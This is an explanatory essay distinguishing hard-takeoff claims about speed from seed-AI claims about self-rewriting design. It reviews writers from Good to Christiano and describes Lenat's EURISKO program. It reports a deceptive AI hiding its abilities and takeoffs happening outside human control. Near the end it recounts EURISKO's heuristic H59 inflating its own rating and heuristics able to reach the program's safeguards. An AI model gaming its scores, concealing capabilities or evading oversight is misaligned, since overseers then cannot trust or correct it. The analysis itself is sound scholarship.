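# Hard takeoff and seed AI as separate claims about speed and architecture

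## What the two claims say and how they came to be merged

Hard takeoff is the claim that artificial intelligence will go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within hours to weeks. Seed AI is a claim about architecture: such an AI will start out as a program designed to understand its own source code and to improve itself by rewriting that code.

Takeoff means the passage from human-level ability to ability far beyond it, however long that takes. A soft takeoff is one that lasts years or decades. Early writers on AI risk often held both claims, and much of their vocabulary is still in use. So a reader who learns that today's leading AI systems are trained networks, not small programs that edit themselves, may conclude that a hard takeoff has become unlikely, and a reader who expects a hard takeoff may picture such a program. Either inference could be right, but neither follows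 from the definitions.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Both claims draw on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He only implied that the process would repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the repetition explicit as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

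Good's argument needs a premise that he did not state. A machine might surpass every human designer, yet the next machine might be so much harder to design that the gains shrink to nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the missing premise explicit. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Even with that premise, the argument does not establish how fast the gains would come, since proportionate gains could arrive once a day or once a decade.

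Good gave no duration for the intelligence explosion, although the word "explosion" suggests speed. He gave a date only for the first ultraintelligent machine, which he thought more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. He came closest to discussing pace in an aside on a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He also thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, people could get from the first to the second by spending more money, before any machine had improved itself or designed a better one.

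Good left the question of design just as open. Since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He guessed only that the first machine would be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reinforcement, much as a child does. His argument doesn't involve a program that rewrites its own source code. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, quoted Good's central passage at length in his essay *Technological Singularity*, and some later writers encountered it there.

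### Source code, neural networks and training runs

Source code is the text that programmers write to make a program. A thermostat's source code might contain a line that turns the heating on whenever the temperature falls below 18 degrees. An owner who prefers 20 can change the number and restart the program. Because source code is text in a file, a program can also edit it and start the new version, even if the program isn't intelligent. A seed AI would have to work out what its own code does and find changes that make it think better, which is far harder.

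A neural network stores its abilities in another way. It consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f* on to other units:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. Large networks have billions of weights or more, which together determine what the network does with any input.

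A training run is the computation that sets the weights, which in the simplest case begin as random numbers. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For the largest modern networks, a single training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. A training program can also work by trial and error, strengthening whatever led to a good result. In 1965, Good sketched a learning rule in which each connection would have a fixed series of possible strengths. A connection that helped to switch a neuron on or off would have a small chance of moving up one level, and a connection that went unused for a while would have a small chance of moving down one.

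A neural network also has source code, which programmers write to tell the computer how to multiply, add and train. But the network's ability at French or chess lies in its weights, not in any line of that code.

### Two ways for AI to improve AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI helps make better AI, which then helps make still better AI. A running program can edit its own code (self-rewriting), or one system can help design and train a separate new one (successor-building). Good's main argument is about successor-building, since his machines design other machines.

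*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term in the same wide sense. It applies the term whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether the AI takes its own files as input or builds an entirely new system. The gains may explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out. This wide sense is useful here because it leaves both the speed and the design open.

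Other writers want a sharper division. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, separates an "easy" version from a "hard" one. In the easy version, AI researchers replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the hard version an AI changes itself in some way beyond adjusting its weights, while keeping the same memories and goals. The post's example of the hard version, which it labels completely unrealistic, is a language model that swaps one type of its internal components for another and somehow does not wreck itself. ("Hard" in that post means difficult and has no connection with hard takeoff, which is unfortunate.)

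Readers disputed whether the division matters in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined the term "seed AI". One reader doubted that an AI's mind would lie mostly in its code. This reader suggested that the code would probably be small and already well tuned, and that the mind would consist of a vast quantity of learned coefficients that the AI might have little power to reorganise. Such an AI could still build a better next generation, but the "self" part of self-improvement might not work. Another reader saw nothing special about "self", arguing that if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference which code it regards as its own.

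Both routes produce a better AI, as the second reader says, but they may take very different amounts of time and labour, so anyone asking how long a takeoff lasts has to distinguish them. That reader also granted that an AI might find it somewhat harder to give a new system the same goals if it wrote the code from scratch.

### How the definitions joined speed to design

A plausible argument first connected the two claims. If the first AI to reach human level can edit its own code, it can improve without waiting for new hardware or human programmers. Each good edit makes it better at editing, and computers are fast, so a hard takeoff looks like the natural result of a seed AI.

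Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with both ideas, was fairly careful to separate them. He expected the jump to take weeks or hours. In *Hard Takeoff* he described recursive self-improvement as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms" and ranked it as the biggest contributor to the notion of a hard takeoff, but added that it was "nowhere near being the only such factor". He pointed out that the arrival of human intelligence had been a break with the past even without recursive self-improvement. He treated self-rewriting as one cause of speed among several, so a hard takeoff could happen without it.

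Reference entries separate the two claims less carefully. The AI takeoff entry on LessWrong, a community website where much of the discussion took place, defines a soft takeoff as an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad, roughly human-level ability) that "would self-improve over a period of years or decades". This definition specifies a mechanism, self-improvement, as well as a length of time. Suppose that human engineers spent twenty years raising AI from human level to far beyond it, and the AI did none of the work. Taken literally, the definition would exclude this case, even though a takeoff that slow would clearly be soft.

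The LessWrong entry is itself inconsistent. It first defines takeoff neutrally, as the process of going from some threshold of capability to superintelligence, and lists whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and the biological enhancement of human cognition among the possible routes to a soft takeoff. Neither route requires an AI that rewrites its own code. The entry then defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and adds that the increase is local and happens without human control. These added conditions concern where the change happens and who controls it, so measuring its speed cannot establish them.

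Definitions of seed AI can also include claims about takeoff. A separate LessWrong entry defines a seed AI as one that improves itself by "recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention", which describes a design. But the next sentence describes the program evolving, over many rounds, to human-equivalent or even superhuman reasoning, and the one after that concerns the starting conditions for a "successful AI takeoff". A program that rewrote itself for forty years without getting past the level of a mouse would fit the design but not reach the expected result, and it is unclear from the entry whether it would count as a seed AI.

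An earlier version of Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement* went further, defining the subject as a process in which early general AI systems "rewrite their own computer code, causing an intelligence explosion". Because this definition includes the explosion, rewriting that led to modest gains or none would not count as recursive self-improvement. Nor would designing a better successor, unless the system also rewrote its own code. Editors have since replaced that wording, and the newer opening sentence describes an AI that repeatedly designs a more capable successor, which is much closer to Good's account.

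Other phrasings also merge the two claims. The foreword to the collected 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who argued for a more gradual and spread-out change, defines the slang word "foom" as AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly, so the word covers both a mechanism and a speed. The title of Yampolskiy's (2015) survey of self-improving software, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, links a design directly to an outcome, although the survey itself analyses limits on computation that could restrict the process.

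Some entries keep the two ideas separate. LessWrong's *recursive self improvement* says that cycles of self-improvement could result in "either a hard or soft AI takeoff". It reserves the term "seed AI", as writers should, for systems whose designers intend recursive self-improvement as the main way of gaining intelligence, and it adds that any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself.

### Four combinations

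A takeoff can be hard or soft, with or without a seed AI, which gives four combinations. The table gives one imagined case for each and leaves out takeoffs of intermediate length.

| | Hard takeoff: hours to weeks | Soft takeoff: years or decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Seed AI** | A program at human level rewrites its own reasoning routines. Each version finds the next improvement sooner, and within a weekend the program is far beyond any human. | A program at human level rewrites its own reasoning routines, but each improvement is harder to find than the last and needs months of testing. It takes thirty years to get far beyond human ability. |
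| **No seed AI** | A neural network passes human level in the first week of a training run and is far beyond it by the third. Human engineers wrote the training program, and nothing rewrites it during the run. | Companies train a new network every year. Each one helps human engineers to design the next, and after fifteen years the latest network is far beyond human ability. |

These possibilities are untested, and a case that is easy to describe may be impossible in practice. The separation of the two claims depends mostly on two cases, the seed AI that needs thirty years and the training run that needs three weeks. If no self-rewriting program could take that long to get far beyond human ability, then any seed AI that took off would do so quickly, and the design would largely determine the speed. If only a self-rewriting program could get there in three weeks, then evidence against seed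 AI would also be evidence against a hard takeoff. If both cases are possible, each claim needs its own evidence.

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, holds that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. It reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce leaps large enough to cause a hard takeoff before recursive self-improvement does. If the site is right that recursive self-improvement is not required, a seed AI is not required either, because a seed AI works by recursive self-improvement.

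The site also says that recursive self-improvement could be gradual, or at least start that way. It cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a "slow takeoff". This gives only limited support for the slow seed AI. Christiano's slow takeoff eventually becomes very fast, so it only partly fits "years or decades". Gradual recursive self-improvement might also consist entirely of AIs building successors, in which case it would not be evidence about how quickly a program could improve by rewriting itself.

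## How short a hard takeoff is and what is being timed

### Early uses

Vernor Vinge was using the term "hard takeoff" by September 1998, when enthusiasts for radical technology were debating his idea of a singularity on the Extropians mailing list. In the exchange between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge distinguished three possible futures: no recognisable singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. He gave no durations for them. He said many different mechanisms could produce each kind of takeoff, and listed AI, biology and the growth of the internet among them. He ranked a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" as the most likely outcome, though he admitted that ranking them was foolish. He apparently had in mind many small networked systems, with no single program at the centre.

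Two days later Yudkowsky estimated that, with a Manhattan Project to help him and as much computing power as a human brain, he could have an AI of superhuman scientific ability running within five years. The singularity would come "somewhere between one hour and one year later". He said he based this estimate on an amateur's understanding of "fast infrastructures" such as nanotechnology, so he was guessing how quickly a superhuman mind could change the physical world as well as how quickly it could think.

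In a comment on the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), Brian Atkins gave a comically exact illustration of a hard takeoff, imagining people looking back on a "period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, suggested perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors". A soft takeoff would take years, and people might never agree on when it had begun or ended. In Roland Berger's interview *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, Vinge allowed a hard takeoff "a few months (or a few hours!)", still too fast, he thought, for any human planning. The blog post *Better word than "singularity"* reported in March 2008 that students of the subject regularly used both terms.

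Yudkowsky's best-known statement appeared in a post of 1 December 2008, later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected "a fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He didn't say whether a takeoff lasting months would count as fast. By "local" he meant that the jump would happen inside one project while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. He wrote that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

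Ten days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not require the jump to happen in a week and would still hold if it took two years. So even the main advocate of "weeks or hours" did not treat that timescale as essential to his conclusions about danger.

### What a duration has to fix

A claim that a takeoff would last "three weeks" means little unless the author specifies the starting and finishing levels of ability, how ability is measured, and which clock is used.

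The starting level matters most, since "human level" can mean an ordinary adult, the best living specialist or a whole research community. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes Yudkowsky's takeoff as lasting anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Vinge had noticed the same problem with technology that enhances human minds, which he thought might develop slowly and then become explosive once it worked. The same takeoff would count as soft if timed from the first experiments and hard if timed from the explosion.

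Yudkowsky often timed the takeoff from a different starting point. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, the jump begins when an AI can improve itself strongly and sustainably, probably well before it could write its own textbook on AI theory. His figure therefore leaves out however many years people spend bringing the AI to that point. The AI could also still be below human level then, so his figure may cover a different part of its development than an estimate of the time from human level to far beyond it.

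Finishing levels vary just as much. In 2008 Yudkowsky required an AI far smarter than anything else around that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop. LessWrong's definition requires an AI capable enough to control the fate of civilisation, which might take longer if control depends on factories or armies. A low enough finishing level puts the transition in the past. Vinge recalled that when he spoke at an AI conference in 1982, a man in the audience said that one version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan took a similar view on the mailing list, arguing that large companies already make things no single person can fully understand, such as the Boeing 747.

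Hanson and Hal Finney, another member of the list, disagreed in 1998 about what to measure. Hanson proposed growth in world product, the total value of what the world produces. Even supposing, for the sake of argument, that total computing power determines growth, he got a doubling time of about two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney thought economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could take them up. Hanson answered that this had always been true, and that the rate at which people absorb change has long limited growth. To illustrate the difficulty, Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest rise in national product.

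There is also the question of whose clock to use. Hanson quoted an early argument of Yudkowsky's that shows how far two clocks can diverge. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers as able as people take over the research. They need two years for the first doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of their work fit into one calendar year, and the two after that into six months. The calendar time for all the doublings is

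2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By the machines' own clock, every doubling takes two years and the process never ends. Yudkowsky replied that he meant this only to illustrate feedback, since nothing guarantees that the doublings would continue.

In 2008 he was still measuring in machine time, counting the operations that a processor carries out one after another. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ of them in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He called this whole range "a narrow window", and it may seem narrow to a reader used to powers of ten. Calendar time is the better measure of how long people would have to respond to a takeoff, because they live by the calendar and a count of processor steps leaves out time spent waiting for an experiment or a delivery.

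### Later definitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom timed the passage from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence and divided it into three classes, based on how much chance people would have to respond. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world output rather than machine intelligence. As Alexander reports it, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if it doubles within a single year with no such four-year doubling beforehand. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires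 100 percent. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but, according to Alexander, gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

| | Hard or fast | Soft or slow | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | Perhaps under 100 hours | Years | A hard takeoff has no obvious precursors |
| Yudkowsky, 2008, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Weeks or hours | Years or decades | The jump is local |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Minutes, hours or days | Decades or centuries, with months or years as "moderate" | None |
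| Christiano, 2018, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* | World output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | A four-year doubling comes first | None |
| LessWrong | Minutes, days or months | Years or decades | A hard takeoff is local and outside human control |

Ordinary cases are classified differently under these definitions. A takeoff of three weeks is hard by Yudkowsky's standard, but it is much longer than Vinge's 100 hours and falls between Bostrom's days and his months. A takeoff of five years is soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom. Classifying either one by Christiano's test requires figures for the economy.

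None of the five mentions source code, though LessWrong's wording and Yudkowsky's preferred starting point include self-improvement. Vinge's example of a hard takeoff in fiction was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", in which the new intelligence consists of engineered living cells.

### Speed, continuity and locality

A fast takeoff need not be discontinuous, though writers on takeoff often use the two words interchangeably. In mathematics, a quantity changes continuously if its change can be made as small as one likes by taking a short enough interval. An AI whose ability grew smoothly and doubled every day would still improve about a thousandfold in ten days.

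Yudkowsky's illustration with the four years of doublings is a more extreme case. If *t* is the number of years since computers took over the research, a smooth curve through all the doublings is

speed = 4 / (4 − *t*)

where a speed of 1 is the speed at the start. The curve has no jump anywhere before the fourth year. Yet the improvement from 1 to 1,000 takes almost the whole four years, and the improvement from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes about 35 hours. Someone who started timing at a speed of 1,000 would record a very hard takeoff on a perfectly continuous curve.

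Smooth progress can also seem sudden to the people living through it. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ, which nobody can measure well, triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about a benchmark, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

A discontinuity is a single large step, usually judged against earlier progress, whereas duration is the time the whole transition takes. Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is the nuclear bomb, which had no slightly worse version before it to give the world a mild warning. But a discontinuous takeoff could still be soft. For example, an AI might jump overnight from the level of a mouse to that of an ordinary adult because someone found a missing idea, and then need forty years to get far beyond people.

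Christiano argues for continuity because whoever can build an impressive machine could usually have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. This is a sensible reason to expect precursors, but it doesn't establish how much earlier they will come, which could be five years or one afternoon. Alexander makes a related point with a comparison he admits is forced. Evolution took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million, to get from something like a chimpanzee to humans, with many intermediate steps. The same fraction of the history of AI research is about one year. AI could pass through every intermediate step in that year and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy.

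Locality is a separate matter. Hanson explained his doubts about it in 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team deliberately built tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and working hypertext. But the team displaced hardly anyone, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He added that competitors copy one another when information leaks, which keeps the leader from getting too far ahead.

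If Hanson was right, a single project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, but the world as a whole could still change very fast. Vinge's favoured outcome in 1998 was a very hard takeoff of this kind, spread across many small systems. A single project could also get far ahead slowly, if one company pulled steadily away from everyone else for twenty years.

Locality affects how much a given duration matters. When Yudkowsky said that two years would be fast enough for his argument, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the takeoff was still local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before. A widespread takeoff would be much harder to conceal for that long.

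### One trajectory with several verdicts

Imagine that AI develops along these dates:

- **1 March 2032:** the best AI system does office work as well as an ordinary adult.
- **1 June 2039:** it matches the best living specialist in every field.
- **20 December 2039:** it matches the combined work of all the world's researchers.
- **10 January 2040:** it does in one day what those researchers together would need ten years to do.

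With the last date as the finish, the same AI's takeoff can be soft or hard depending on what "human level" means. If it means an ordinary adult, the takeoff lasts seven years and ten months and is soft, though Bostrom would class it as moderate. If it means the best specialist, the takeoff lasts just over seven months. Yudkowsky's 2008 wording doesn't classify a takeoff of that length, which falls between his weeks and his years. Bostrom would call it moderate, and it is short enough to be hard under LessWrong's definition, which allows months. If human level means the whole community of researchers, the takeoff lasts three weeks and is hard by Yudkowsky's standard.

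A takeoff that is hard in calendar time may not be hard in the AI's subjective time. If the AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person during the last three weeks, it experiences them as about 57 years.

Suppose that factories take time to build and regulators are cautious, so the AI affects the economy only gradually. World output doubles between January 2040 and January 2044, again by January 2046, and once more by January 2047. The four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though the last stage of the AI's own improvement took three weeks. Now suppose that the AI's owners keep it off the market until January 2046, while the economy grows at its usual 3 percent a year, and that its release doubles world output within the year. This takeoff is fast by the same test, although every date in the list is unchanged.

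Yudkowsky has raised this kind of objection to Christiano's test, arguing that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until it was already dangerous, and that a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. In either case, the output figures would look normal for too long. An advantage of the test is that economists already collect these figures, whereas there is no agreed scale for the distance between an ordinary adult and a superintelligence.

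### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Specialists still remember the original sense of hard takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the scenarios of "a decade or two ago", in which a small team's system typically went from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. This is a fair account of what people used to imagine, but duration is only one part of it, along with very little computing power and recursive self-improvement.

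In more recent discussion, "fast takeoff" often means months or a few years. For example, in the blog post *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the commentator daveshap says the term originally meant a change over days or even hours, which he dismisses as science fiction. He applies it instead to a ramp of about three years, which he gets by extending a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and he allows a couple more years for businesses to adopt the results. He concedes that a term covering both minutes and years becomes useless. He also credits Yudkowsky with coining "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s, although Vinge was already writing about hard takeoffs in 1998.

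The meaning of "slow takeoff" has also changed. Under Christiano's test, the world economy could be growing more than six times as fast as it does now in the middle of a "slow" takeoff. In the title of an Alignment Forum post, Raymond Arnold called "slow" a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually". A forecaster who predicts a fast takeoff today may therefore expect a longer transition than Vinge would have called hard, and one who predicts a slow takeoff may expect that within a decade the economy will be doubling every year.

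## What a seed AI was designed to be

The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff changed, but the meaning of "seed AI" stayed fairly stable, partly because Yudkowsky defined it early. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explained how to build "a self-improving or 'seed' AI". The Foresight Institute's news item *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* quotes him defining the term as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Both abilities matter because a program might have one without the other.

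Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and again in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which went online in 2002 and came out in 2007 as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. *Levels of Organization* defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Most of the paper is about what such a program would need before it could improve itself at all.

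### A weak mind with all its parts

A seed AI would start out "primitive", by which Yudkowsky meant that its abilities would be poor, not that the program would be short or simple. It would have a full set of subsystems on five levels, which he called code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each might be crude, but together they would make up "a complete but imbecilic mind". A car builder who followed the same plan would first build a feeble car that runs, and perfect the engine later.

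He wanted a complete mind from the start because any intelligence in the whole system, however slight, could then help to build the rest. A seed AI would begin with weak general intelligence and acquire most of its complexity afterwards. Humans evolved in the opposite order. Our ancestors accumulated very complex specialised abilities over hundreds of millions of years, and general intelligence came last, so the older parts of the brain have had little time to adapt to it.

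A seed AI of this design could not be a few pages of ingenious code that bootstrap themselves into a mind, as is popularly imagined. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence, which he attributed to "physics envy". He described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The closest he came to giving a size was to remark that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a human being. At 50 characters a line, that is equivalent to about 15 million lines of code.

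### A sense for code

Human vision turns patches of light into edges, surfaces and objects before conscious thought begins, so people see a chair without having to deduce that it is there. Programmers have no comparable faculty for code, so they must deduce, for example, that a loop runs once too often. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, and blamed the lack of such a faculty for the fragility of software.

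His remedy was to give the AI a sensory modality for code, which he called "codic". It would let the AI perceive the structure of a program much as we see a chair. It might interpret a simplified language for teaching basic concepts, the procedures that the AI's thought processes use, the programming language of its source code, and the machine code that its hardware runs. He suggested that an AI with this sense might become a better programmer than any human while its general intelligence was still below ours.

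That hypothesis rests on an analogy with vision. Yudkowsky made it conditional on programmers first mastering the general design of sensory modalities, which they had not done. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* opens with a joke about a programmer who writes thousands of working lines a day until he learns about loops, which tell a computer to repeat an instruction. The joke suggests another reason for caution, which is that seeing each line clearly helps less than having an idea that makes most of the lines unnecessary.

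### Knowledge of what each part is for

To improve itself deliberately, a program needs to know what its parts contribute to the whole. Yudkowsky divided this knowledge into four stages:

1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the method that the code carries out. Optimising compilers, the ordinary tools that translate programs into faster machine code, already do this, and he did not count it as real understanding.
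2. It can exchange one method for another because it knows what the code is for. His example was a stack, a store from which a program takes back the most recent item first. Programmers can build one from an array (a row of numbered slots) or from a linked list (a chain of items, each pointing to the next). The AI would know that both do the same job.
3. It can trace a connection between a simple measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly it recalls a useful concept, and the particular algorithms responsible. It could then invent and test new algorithms.
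4. It understands intelligence as the product of the whole system, and can invent a new mental process and fit it in.

In 2002 he judged that even the second stage was out of reach if the AI had to work out the equivalence for itself. He also thought that an AI at the third or fourth stage could invent algorithms, but that they might be worse than the ones its programmers had already written.

### Deliberate redesign and blind variation

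Natural selection also improves designs, and it has produced the only general intelligence we know of. It does so without understanding, by keeping whichever random variations help their owners to reproduce. Yudkowsky illustrated its main weakness with a simplified eye. Suppose an eye needs a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each of which depends on a separate gene that one individual in five carries. The chance that an individual has all five is

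(1/5)⁵ = 1/3125

A complete eye would rarely appear all at once, so natural selection has to build complicated organs through steps that each bring some advantage at the time. A human designer can plan all the parts together, even though none of them works alone. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to redesign itself in this way, making several coordinated changes for a known purpose.

He saw some use for blind methods. He acknowledged that evolution had probably put far more total effort into the simpler levels of the human design than a programming team could. Seed AI projects might also use artificial evolution on small parts whose performance was easy to measure. But relying on unintelligent trial and error to build something intelligent seemed perverse to him.

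The paper draws a related distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a fixed process works on a growing stock of material. The main example is human culture, in which knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge while the brain stays much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the process that produces them. In the mailing-list post *Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky treated learning as the weak kind and also distinguished deliberately changing the contents of one's mind from deliberately changing one's source code.

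Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do almost all of the work for a long time, while the AI improved small components against measures they supplied. Later, the AI might make the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but fewer of them. LessWrong's phrase "without human intervention" therefore describes the end of the process much better than the beginning.

Some descriptions, such as Trenor's *Seed AI*, also require a seed AI to keep its original goals through every rewrite. Anyone building a seed AI should want this, but a program that lost its goals while rewriting itself would still be self-rewriting, so stable goals are better treated as a condition for safety than as part of the definition.

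The 2002 paper gives no timetable. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no idea how fast progress will occur" once an AI could keep improving without its programmers. Elsewhere, however, he inferred from the same design that a takeoff might last hours or weeks.

### EURISKO

Long before the term "seed AI" existed, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a program that edited some of its own rules. It grew out of his earlier program AM, which looked for new mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code. AM eventually stalled because it could not find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the areas of mathematics it opened up. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) described his attempt to remove that limit by having the new program discover heuristics too.

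EURISKO stored every concept as a record with labelled slots. The record for a weapon in a game had slots for its accuracy and for how much it was worth having. A heuristic had the same kind of record, with slots for when it applied, what it did and how well it had performed. Heuristics worked by examining and changing records, so they could examine and change one another.

One heuristic, for example, was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to another heuristic, H12, whose preliminary test required several conditions to hold together. EURISKO replaced "and" with "or", so that any one condition was enough. The new version passed the preliminary test much more often, but was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in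 the conditions of a heuristic, became permanent.

**The war game**

EURISKO became famous for its success in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game about designing fleets of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, far too many combinations to try systematically. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports about 10,000 simulated battles. Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computer time.

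EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle against 20 big ships, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After the second, EURISKO had 70 and the enemy 11, and after two more, EURISKO had 46 and the enemy one. The program also found loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. After the first hit, 100 remained and the ship could fight as before.

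EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, which was fast and unarmoured. To design it, EURISKO reused a general heuristic from the first year that favoured nearly extreme designs. This is fairly good evidence that it had learned something more general than how to build one winning fleet.

EURISKO is weaker evidence of a program improving itself unaided. About every 12 hours of running time, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40 percent. A commenter on the forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suspects that even 40 percent is generous, since Lenat was promoting his software. The commenter offers no measurement, and outsiders had little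 chance to make one for decades because, according to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, the code did not become available until Lenat's death in 2023.

**Where the self-improvement stopped**

EURISKO was least successful at editing its main control loop, which Lenat had stored as records like any others so that the program could change it. He reported that these changes "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. EURISKO was a little more successful with smaller pieces of code. For example, it learned to replace one equality test with a faster one that could often be used instead. Most such replacements introduced bugs, but a few improved the program.

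Lenat compared a large program to a mechanism with thousands of parts in an unstable balance, where a random change is likely to break something. His main solution was to split the heuristics into smaller pieces. At first each one had two big blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and edits to them nearly always failed. Over several years, he and later EURISKO itself divided these blocks among many specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then produced a high proportion of useful heuristics, largely because of the better notation, most of which a human had devised.

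EURISKO also found ways to score well without improving. Lenat learned that one heuristic, H59, had quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable new conjectures. Heuristics could reach all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards written in it. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it, which made EURISKO more reliable but meant it could no longer edit all of its own code.

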